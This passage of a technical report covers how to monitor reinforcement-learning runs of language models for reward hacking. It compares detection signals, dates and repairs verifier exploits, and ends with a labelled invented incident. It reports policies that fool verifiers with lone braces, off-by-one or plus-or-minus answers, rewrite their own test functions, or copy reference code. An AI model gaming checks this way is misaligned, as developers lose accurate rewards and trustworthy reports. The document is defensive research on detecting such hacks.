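The growth rate is plausible for a fast exploit. In the six runs where Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, the starting share, acceptance rate and onset step imply growth of roughly 0.03 to 0.05 per step. The starting share is the more doubtful assumption. Those patterns began at 1.4% to 2.6% of responses, and Lyu and colleagues' fitted formula would put the onset of this much rarer exploit beyond step 1,100. The modelled run instead assumes that rare exploits grow exponentially, so it is useful for comparing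 signals but not for forecasting when an exploit will appear.

The checks are as follows:

- **Short-answer count.** Every ten steps, a script counts the accepted responses of fewer than five tokens among the last 2,560. The starting rate gives 2.6, and the alarm sounds at 10.
- **Regrading.** Every ten steps, the training verifier grades the same 2,560 responses against wrong reference answers. The alarm also sounds at 10 acceptances.
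- **Fresh canaries.** Every ten steps, the policy answers 256 canary problems. The alarm sounds when four pass.
- **Rescoring.** Every ten steps, a reference checker grades 1,000 of the saved responses. The disagreement rate starts at 2%, and the alarm sounds at 37 disagreements.
- **Human audit.** Every 50 steps, someone reads 60 accepted responses from the last ten steps. One lone brace is enough for an alarm.
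- **Length percentile.** Every ten steps, a script computes the 5th percentile of response length. The alarm sounds when it falls below five tokens.
- **Held-out accuracy.** Every 50 steps, the policy answers 500 problems, and a sound checker grades them. Without the exploit, accuracy would rise from 40% to 45% over 100 steps and stay there. The alarm sounds when it is 9.3 points below the start, which is three standard errors of the difference.

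If the exploit stayed at its starting rate, each of the first four checks would raise a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs with 100 checks. Checks draw responses at random, so the table gives the average alarm step, rounded to the nearest five.

| Signal | Average alarm step | Share using the exploit | Exploits rewarded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer count | 35 | 0.6% | 24 |
| Regrading | 35 | 0.6% | 24 |
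| Fresh canaries | 55 | 1.5% | 74 |
| Rescoring | 65 | 2.5% | 125 |
| Human audit, before reading time | 65 | 2.5% | 125 |
| Length percentile | 90 | 8% | 440 |
| Held-out accuracy | 150 | 64% | 5,300 |

Under Lyu and colleagues' onset rule, this exploit counts as established at step 80, after about 270 rewards, which is within the range seen in their main runs. The first four checks therefore fire 15 to 45 steps before that point.

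Held-out accuracy is the last signal to fire, by a wide margin. At step 100, the policy uses the exploit on 13% of problems but has improved on the rest, so its accuracy is 39.2%, almost the same as at the start. On the accuracy curve, this looks like a policy that has stopped improving.

The human audit detects the exploit as early as rescoring does only if reading takes no time. Reading 60 responses at three minutes each takes three hours. The main runs of Lyu and colleagues averaged 4.8 hours for 300 steps, or about a minute per step, so training would advance nearly 190 steps during the reading. The reader would report the exploit around step 250, when more than 99% of responses used it. In a larger run with ten minutes per step, training would advance 18 steps during the same reading.

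Step duration can signal exploits that shorten responses without extra computation. Runs in which a pattern took over finished in 2.7 hours, compared with 5.5 to 7 hours for the others.

### Slower growth and harder exploits

The next table repeats the calculation three times, with one change each time. In the first case, the exploit spreads more slowly. Its log odds grow by 0.01 per step, so its share passes 5% near step 396 and 50% near step 691. In the second case, the exploit grows at the original speed but never passes on a canary or against a wrong reference. This might happen if the verifier accepts any very short answer that contains the first digit of the reference. In the third case, the exploit passes on canaries but looks like ordinary work, for example when the verifier accepts any negative number.

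| Signal | Original | Five times slower | Fails on canaries | Looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-answer count | 35 | 115 | 35 | never |
| Regrading | 35 | 115 | never | 35 |
| Fresh canaries | 55 | 210 | never | 55 |
| Rescoring | 65 | 260 | 65 | 65 |
| Human audit, before reading time | 65 | 150 | 65 | 90 |
| Length percentile | 90 | 405 | 90 | never |
| Held-out accuracy | 150 | 635 | 150 | 150 |

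("Never" means that only a false alarm could occur.)

In the slow run, at ten minutes per step, the human audit finishes near step 170, before rescoring and well before fresh canaries. A reader who sees one brace marked correct knows that something is wrong, whereas the automatic checks have to wait until the count exceeds what chance could produce. At one minute per step, the reading time cancels this advantage, and the audit finishes around step 340.

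Whether rescoring raises its alarm earlier in the slow run or the fast run depends on the measure. The slow run's alarm comes at a smaller share, when 1.3% of responses use the exploit, compared with 2.5% in the fast run. But about 320 exploits have been rewarded by then, compared with 125 in the fast run, because the exploit spends more steps at each share. A team that plans to roll back to an earlier checkpoint will care most about the step at which the alarm fires, and one that plans to continue from the current policy will care more about the share.

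When responses that use an exploit look normal, length statistics don't help detect it. The audit is also slower, because the reader must distinguish the exploit from mistakes the verifier already accepted. About 2% of accepted responses were wrong from the start, so the alarm in this case requires four wrong answers among 60.

An exploit such as answering 12001 for 12000 combines both difficulties, so rescoring gives the first warning, at step 65, and the audit gives the second, at step 90.

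Held-out accuracy can also fail to reveal exploits that coexist with correct work. An alarm triggered by a drop in accuracy would never go off during a plateau like those of Egashira and colleagues.

### What the order depends on

The modelled alarms differ mainly because each check needs a different exploit share before it can tell the exploit from the background. If one check needs a share *c* times as large as another, and the log odds grow by *g* per step, the first check sounds later by about

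ln(c) / g steps

while the exploit is still rare. Rescoring needs a share a little over four times as large as the short-answer count does. This costs about 30 steps at a growth of 0.05 and about 145 steps at 0.01. Improving the sensitivity of a check is therefore worth most against slow exploits.

Rescoring needs the larger share because it grades 1,000 responses instead of 2,560, and because the reference checker disagrees with the verifier on 2% of responses before any exploit spreads. A team can address both problems with a program that compares integer answers exactly, which can grade all 2,560 responses. If the program's starting disagreement rate is only 0.1%, the calculation is the same as for the short-answer count, and its alarm also comes at about step 35. The program would also catch the 12001 exploit.

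The interval between checks matters most for exploits that spread quickly. After an exploit becomes detectable, the next check comes half an interval later on average. With 50 steps between checks, the average wait is 25 steps, during which the exploit's share grows about 3.5-fold at a growth rate of 0.05 per step, but only 1.3-fold at 0.01.

Reading individual canary passes can give a much earlier warning than either change. If someone reads every response that passes a canary instead of waiting for four passes, they find the first exploit at about step 20 on average in the original run and step 35 in the slow one. At a pass rate of 0.1%, 100 checks of 256 canaries produce about 26 passes, and reading them all takes less than an hour and a half. The team can still stop the run automatically at four passes and have someone read each pass as it appears.

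For the same reason, canary passes are worth reading before the run begins. At the modelled starting rate, a sample of 4,096 canary responses from the starting policy would contain about four exploits, with a 98% chance of at least one. With 1,000 responses, that chance falls to 63%. But real exploits can start at much lower rates. The base policy of Lyu and colleagues wrote its known patterns in about 0.01% of responses.

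### A monitoring schedule

The schedule below is a suggestion based on these calculations. The small budget is for a run like those of Lyu and colleagues, with one graphics card, a few hundred steps and one person who can spare some time during the run. The large budget is for a run with thousands of steps that take several minutes each and a few people who can read mathematics.

| When | Small budget | Large budget |
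|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Have the starting policy answer 1,000 canaries and read every pass | Answer 4,096 canaries and read every pass; rescore 10,000 ordinary responses for a baseline |
| Every step | Log very short, empty and truncated accepted responses; flag strings accepted for unequal references; compare integer answers exactly | The same, split by problem difficulty and answer type |
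| Every 10 steps | Regrade 640 saved responses against wrong references and read the passes | Regrade all saved responses, run 256 fresh canaries and rescore 1,000 responses with a mixed checker |
| Every 50 steps | Read ten newly accepted answer strings, which takes half an hour | Read a full audit sample; test 500 held-out problems and report each answer type separately |
| At wider intervals | Test held-out accuracy at the start and end | Compare recent responses with those of the starting policy |

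In the small schedule, each step has 256 responses, so the training verifier gives 2,560 verdicts every ten steps, and regrading adds 25% to that work. If the training verifier is rule-based, regrading everything takes almost no extra compute. The reading takes half an hour, or about 30 steps at a minute per step, so the reader finishes before the next batch is due.

The large schedule uses fresh canaries as well as regraded responses because saved responses cover only the problems the policy trained on in the last ten steps, while a fixed set of canaries can include more hard problems and unusual answer types. Regrading is mainly meant to catch exploits that depend on the reference answer, which canaries miss.

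Either schedule should continue unchanged until the run ends, even after an alarm, because a different exploit can take hold after the first. This happened in three of the runs with two planted patterns, after 10 steps in one run, 20 in another and 130 in the third.

### The missing comparison

We found no study that measures when several of these signals fire on the same mathematics run, so the ranking above is based on a model with assumed growth rates, sample sizes and background errors.

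Several studies come close to measuring how early each signal fires. Huang and colleagues plotted the training reward, the GPT-4o reward and benchmark accuracy for the same run, but did not report the step at which accuracy fell. Li, Wu and Liu ran ten training runs on competition problems and plotted response length and the number of wrong responses that the checker accepted. The average number of these wrong responses crossed their threshold for a collapse near step 200, while average length drifted downwards. They did not set an alarm on either curve, and the averages don't show how suddenly each run changed.

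Wang, Pham and colleagues compared three detectors on the same mathematics responses, but reported classification scores, not alarm times. The most direct comparison of alarm times is between the two automatic readers that Wang, Hao and colleagues used on open-ended answers.

A team that has saved every response from a run could fill this gap without training many new models, by replaying the log, applying each detector at its planned interval, and recording when each first raises an alarm. *SimHack* reports keeping the responses, rewards and detected cheating for every step of its 325 runs and plans to release them, which would allow this comparison for code. For mathematics, the replay would need runs with several kinds of exploits, including some that look like ordinary work, and some healthy runs to count false alarms.

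## When an alarm fires: confirming the exploit and dating its start

An alarm means only that some number has crossed a limit. The cause may be an exploit, or a change in the problems, the settings or the checkers. The team has to find out which, and then decide what to do with a run that may represent days of compute. A workable order is:

1. Save the current checkpoint with the optimizer's state, and turn off any automatic deletion of older checkpoints and responses.
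2. Check for harmless causes.
3. Sort the suspect responses into groups and write each group down as a rule.
4. Build answers from the rule and submit them to the verifier.
5. Find the step at which the pattern began to spread.
6. Continue, pause or roll back, and repair the verifier.
7. Measure new baselines and restart the monitoring.

Step 1 is urgent because training software often deletes old checkpoints to save disk space. Once deletion is off, the run can continue during the investigation because the team can still return to any earlier checkpoint.

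### Harmless causes

The quickest test is to regrade old responses. The team takes 1,000 responses that both checkers graded early in the run, grades them again with the current software and compares the verdicts. The responses are the same, so any difference comes from the checkers. (A language model that samples its output will change a few verdicts anyway, so the team should regrade twice to see how many.)

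This test catches library updates, which can have large effects. Xin found that two configurations of one mathematics library disagreed on 49.9% of pairs of equivalent answers. In the same audit, the share of answers in scientific notation that each checker accepted ranged from 0% to 100%. Xin recommends reporting each checker's identity, version, extraction settings and runtime. A team that logs these at every check can often find the cause of a false alarm in the log.

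A change in the mix of problems can raise the disagreement rate even when the policy hasn't changed. Suppose the two checkers disagree on 1% of responses to easy problems and 6% of responses to hard ones. With 80% easy problems, the overall rate is 2%. If the training schedule reduces the share of easy problems to 40%, the rate rises to 4%, which is above the earlier limit of 37 in 1,000. Weighting the new rates for easy and hard problems by the old proportions brings the overall rate back to 2%.

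A lower length limit cuts off more responses before the final box, and in Lyu and colleagues' set-up the verifier then receives the last 1,000 characters. The team can cut earlier saved responses at the new limit and regrade them to see how much of the rise the lower limit explains. To test a higher limit, it has to generate new responses from an old checkpoint. A lower limit can do harm if the verifier finishes incomplete solutions itself, as General-Verifier did, because more truncation then gives the policy more to exploit.

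When the reference checker is rule-based, the most likely cause of an alarm is correct answers in a new format. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. If someone reads 20 disagreements and finds that 15 are correct answers the reference misread, the team should fix the parsing and rescore the same sample. The disagreement rate may still be above its baseline afterward, because a format change and an exploit can happen together.

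### From suspect responses to a proven rule

Grouping by exact answer string immediately finds an exploit in which the answer is a lone brace. When an exploit has no fixed string, it helps to group by how the answer relates to the reference. For example, 12001 and 50001 are different strings, but each is one more than its reference.

A rule for detecting the exploit should state which problems it applies to and what the response does, for example "the reference is an integer of at least 10,000, and the answer is one more than the reference". It also must not match honest responses. Lyu and colleagues' detectors matched all 6,123 worthless answers in a labelled collection and flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions. A team can check its own rule for false matches by running it on saved correct responses.

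The next step is to apply the rule to a few hundred problems without using the policy, and to submit the resulting answers with the same prompt, extraction and decoding as in training. A control group of ordinary wrong answers shows how often the verifier errs anyway. For the off-by-one rule, the team would test 200 problems with reference answers above 10,000 and 200 with reference answers below. If the verifier accepts the off-by-one answers in the first set and rejects those in the second, the rule is right.

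If the checker rejects both sets, the rule describes the wrong feature. The team can take the policy's accepted responses, remove one feature at a time (the opening sentence, the units, the extra box), and see which removal makes the checker reject them.

The test doesn't show whether training is spreading the pattern. For that, the team has to count it over time.

### Dating the start

If the run saved its responses and the rule is a short program, the team can count matches at every step within minutes. A search over selected steps is necessary only when each measurement takes a lot of compute, for example when old checkpoints have to generate new responses for a large model to grade.

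Bisection takes few tests to find where the exploit began. If the last of 100 checkpoints shows the exploit, the team tests checkpoint 50. If that checkpoint is clean, the exploit began between checkpoints 51 and 100; otherwise, it began between 1 and 50. Each test halves the range, so seven tests are enough (2⁷ = 128).

If one check in a bisection gives the wrong result, the search continues in the wrong half of the remaining checkpoints, and no later check corrects the error. By the earlier figures, a single check of 1,000 responses with a limit of 37 misses a disagreement rate of 4% about 28% of the time. Because a miss moves the search to later checkpoints, bisection tends to date an exploit too late. Rescoring the two or three checkpoints before the one it identifies, with larger samples, reduces this risk.

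The method also assumes the exploit's rate only rises. Wu and Tang found an exception in programming, where the policy could overwrite the function that tested its code. In roughly the first ten steps, the policy often rewrote the tests, but with assertions that its own solutions couldn't pass. Between steps 10 and 25 it mostly attempted honest solutions. After that it went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that always passed. The pattern appeared with both models and in all five random seeds.

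In that run, attempts to cheat were common from the first step, but successful cheating began around step 25. The team should therefore count all matches as well as accepted ones, and date the start of each separately. If measuring every checkpoint is impractical, the team can score every tenth one and then bisect inside the earliest interval that shows a rise. This takes about 14 measurements for 100 checkpoints, but it can miss a rise that lasts only a few checkpoints.

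Rolling back to the quiet period would not have helped much here. Wu and Tang limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, and successful cheating began sooner when the limit was lower. With easier problems, one of the two models never returned to cheating. A run that restarts at step 20 with the same loophole and as little honest reward will probably return to cheating. A mathematics policy can't edit its checker, but it could drop a string that fails early and later find a variant that works.

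### Continuing, pausing or rolling back

| Choice | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | The cause is harmless, or the pattern isn't spreading | A wrong diagnosis lets the exploit spread |
| Pause | The investigation will take hours and the hardware has other uses | Lost time if the alarm was false |
| Repair the verifier and continue | The exploit is known and still uncommon | The habit survives, or a variant gets past the repair |
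| Repair the verifier and roll back | The exploit is widespread or accuracy has fallen | Lost steps, and a checkpoint that already contains the exploit |

The model often already uses the exploit at the last checkpoint before the alarm. In the previous section's modelled run, the rescoring alarm fired at step 65 on average. If the team returned to a checkpoint from step 50, 1.2% of responses would already use the exploit, 12 times the starting share. If training resumed with the same verifier, the exploit would return to the alarm level 15 steps later.

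The checkpoint with the best benchmark score isn't necessarily free of exploits, as the medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues showed. If the exploit came from the fine-tuning data, no checkpoint of the run predates it.

Trying the repair on the current policy first can save steps. Suppose a rollback would discard R steps and the trial takes T steps. If the trial works, the team loses nothing, and if it fails, it loses R + T. With a probability P of success, trying first loses fewer steps on average when

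P > T / (R + T)

For a rollback of 190 steps and a trial of 50, the trial is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 21%. This calculation counts only steps and assumes the team can tell whether the trial worked, which is hard if the policy may have moved to a variant nobody has described.

### Training on from a policy that already cheats

The best evidence on such trials comes from programming tasks and number puzzles. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from checkpoints of 3- and 4-billion-parameter models, when about a quarter of the training responses were hacks. They trained the models for 40 more steps with a stronger checker that graded some or all of the accepted responses.

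Correct grading alone did not reliably stop the cheating. In the programming task, the stronger checker graded every accepted response and gave hacks the same reward as ordinary failures, but hacks still made up 21%, 1.4% and 8.4% of responses over the last ten steps in three seeds.

GRPO's group scoring explains part of this. If two responses in a group of eight are accepted hacks and the other six fail, each hack gets an advantage of 1.73. Regrading the hacks to 0 gives all eight the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li, Wang and colleagues instead set the reward for a hack as far below a failure as a pass is above it. If a failure gets 0 and a pass gets 1, a hack gets −1, and each hack in this group has an advantage of −1.73. When they applied this penalty to every accepted hack, hacking disappeared in all three seeds.

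The order of checking also mattered. With the penalty and enough checks for a third of the accepted responses, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps, while checking groups in random order left it at 36% to 52%. Checks do more in groups with few passes because hacks get their largest advantages there.

Early success in a trial can be misleading. In one run with fewer checks and a heavier penalty, hacking fell to 2% by steps 16 to 20, rose to 10% by step 40, and reached 45% within the first ten steps of a continuation. The researchers did not test whether hacking would return in the successful runs if training continued longer.

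### Mixing a trusted checker into the reward

A team may be unable to repair the verifier or to run the reference checker at every step. Egashira and colleagues tested a compromise on their decimal sums, using the exact checker to set the reward at regular intervals and the flawed verifier at all other steps.

Using the exact checker every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent the plateau that some flaws otherwise caused. The true reward kept rising, and the run looked merely delayed. With a flaw that caused collapse, using the exact checker every tenth step only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the checker every second step.

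In most cases the policy kept the trigger anyway, and the flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct working. From then on, it learned only from the steps with the exact checker. If the team later stopped using the exact checker, the policy would pass the flawed verifier whether or not its answers were right.

These runs lasted 500 steps and mixed in the exact checker throughout, so they don't test whether adding it after the policy has learned the trigger would rescue a run. The exact checker also couldn't make mistakes on sums. If a language model sets some of the rewards, it is no longer an independent reference, so the team would need a different reference for monitoring.

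### Restarting the monitoring

Repairing one exploit leaves the others, and one of them can soon replace it, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern. Fine-tuning a verifier to reject the strings that fooled it can also leave other exploits. Gupta and Joshi report that a new search found strings that the fine-tuned verifiers accepted on 8.75% to 31% of problems.

*Gaia2* (2026) describes an exploit outside mathematics. An agent filled its tool calls with strings of increasingly complex code until the language model grading them accepted wrong results. After the developers added a general check on output style, they saw no further hacking in follow-up runs.

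*Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write programs for graphics cards. The first model, a smaller one, copied the reference implementation instead of writing its own. The developers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model because they expected a more capable model to earn more reward legitimately. On tasks that asked for several operations in one program, the new model combined the simple operations but called an existing library for the computationally heavy ones. The developers then gave zero reward to any response that called the library's functions.

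After a repair, the old baselines no longer apply. The team should:

- rescore responses from the checkpoint where training resumes, and set the disagreement limit from that result;
- repeat the audit of worthless answers on the repaired verifier, and measure how often the resumed policy writes each pattern;
- reset the running sums of the CUSUM tests;
- replace the known exploit that served to test the canaries, because the repaired verifier should now reject it;
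- keep the rule for the old exploit as a permanent detector, counting every match whether or not the verifier accepts it.

The repair also needs testing on correct responses. A rule that is too broad can reject some of them, and the policy will then learn to avoid a harmless format.

### An invented incident

In a made-up example, a team trains a policy for 2,000 steps, with 256 responses and two minutes per step, and saves a checkpoint every 50 steps. The training verifier is a language model. Every ten steps, a mixed reference checker rescores 1,000 responses. The two normally disagree on 2% of responses, and the alarm limit is 37 disagreements. The alarm fires at step 590, when the reference checker finds 39.

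The team pauses the run and regrades 1,000 responses from step 100, and every verdict matches the stored one. The mix of problems and the length limit haven't changed. Two people read the 39 responses and find 14 correct answers that the reference grader misread, 6 unrelated errors, and 19 cases where the policy boxed an answer such as "±7" when the reference answer is a single number.

The rule is therefore "a plus-or-minus sign before the right number, when the reference has one value". The team tests it on 200 problems. The verifier accepts 176 answers with the plus-or-minus sign but only two with the wrong sign, so the policy can earn the reward without working out the sign. Canaries missed this exploit because it works only when the number is right.

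A script then counts matches in all the saved responses:

| Steps | Matches among 2,560 responses |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 4 |
| 401–410 | 6 |
| 471–480 | 13 |
| 541–550 | 28 |
| 581–590 | 43 |

Counts of about five vary by chance between zero and 11, so the pattern was clearly spreading by step 480, more than 100 steps before the alarm. The checkpoint from step 550 is too late, and the one from step 450 may already show a slight rise, so the team chooses the one from step 400. Returning to it would discard 190 steps, or more than six hours of training.

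The team adds a rule that rejects the double sign when the reference has one value. The repaired verifier rejects all 176 answers it had wrongly accepted and none of 500 correct saved responses. Only 1.7% of current responses match the pattern, and most of them share a group with honest solutions, so the repair should make the pattern less common. The team estimates that the chance of success is well above the 21% needed to justify a 50-step trial.

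The team decides to continue from step 590 and sets three conditions for the run to meet by step 640. There must be at most 11 matches per 2,560 responses, the disagreement rate must be back at its baseline, and a reader must find no new trick in 20 accepted responses to problems where the sign is hard to determine. If any condition fails, the team restarts the run from step 400 with the repaired verifier. If all three hold, the team still keeps the step 400 checkpoint for another 200 steps in case the pattern comes back.
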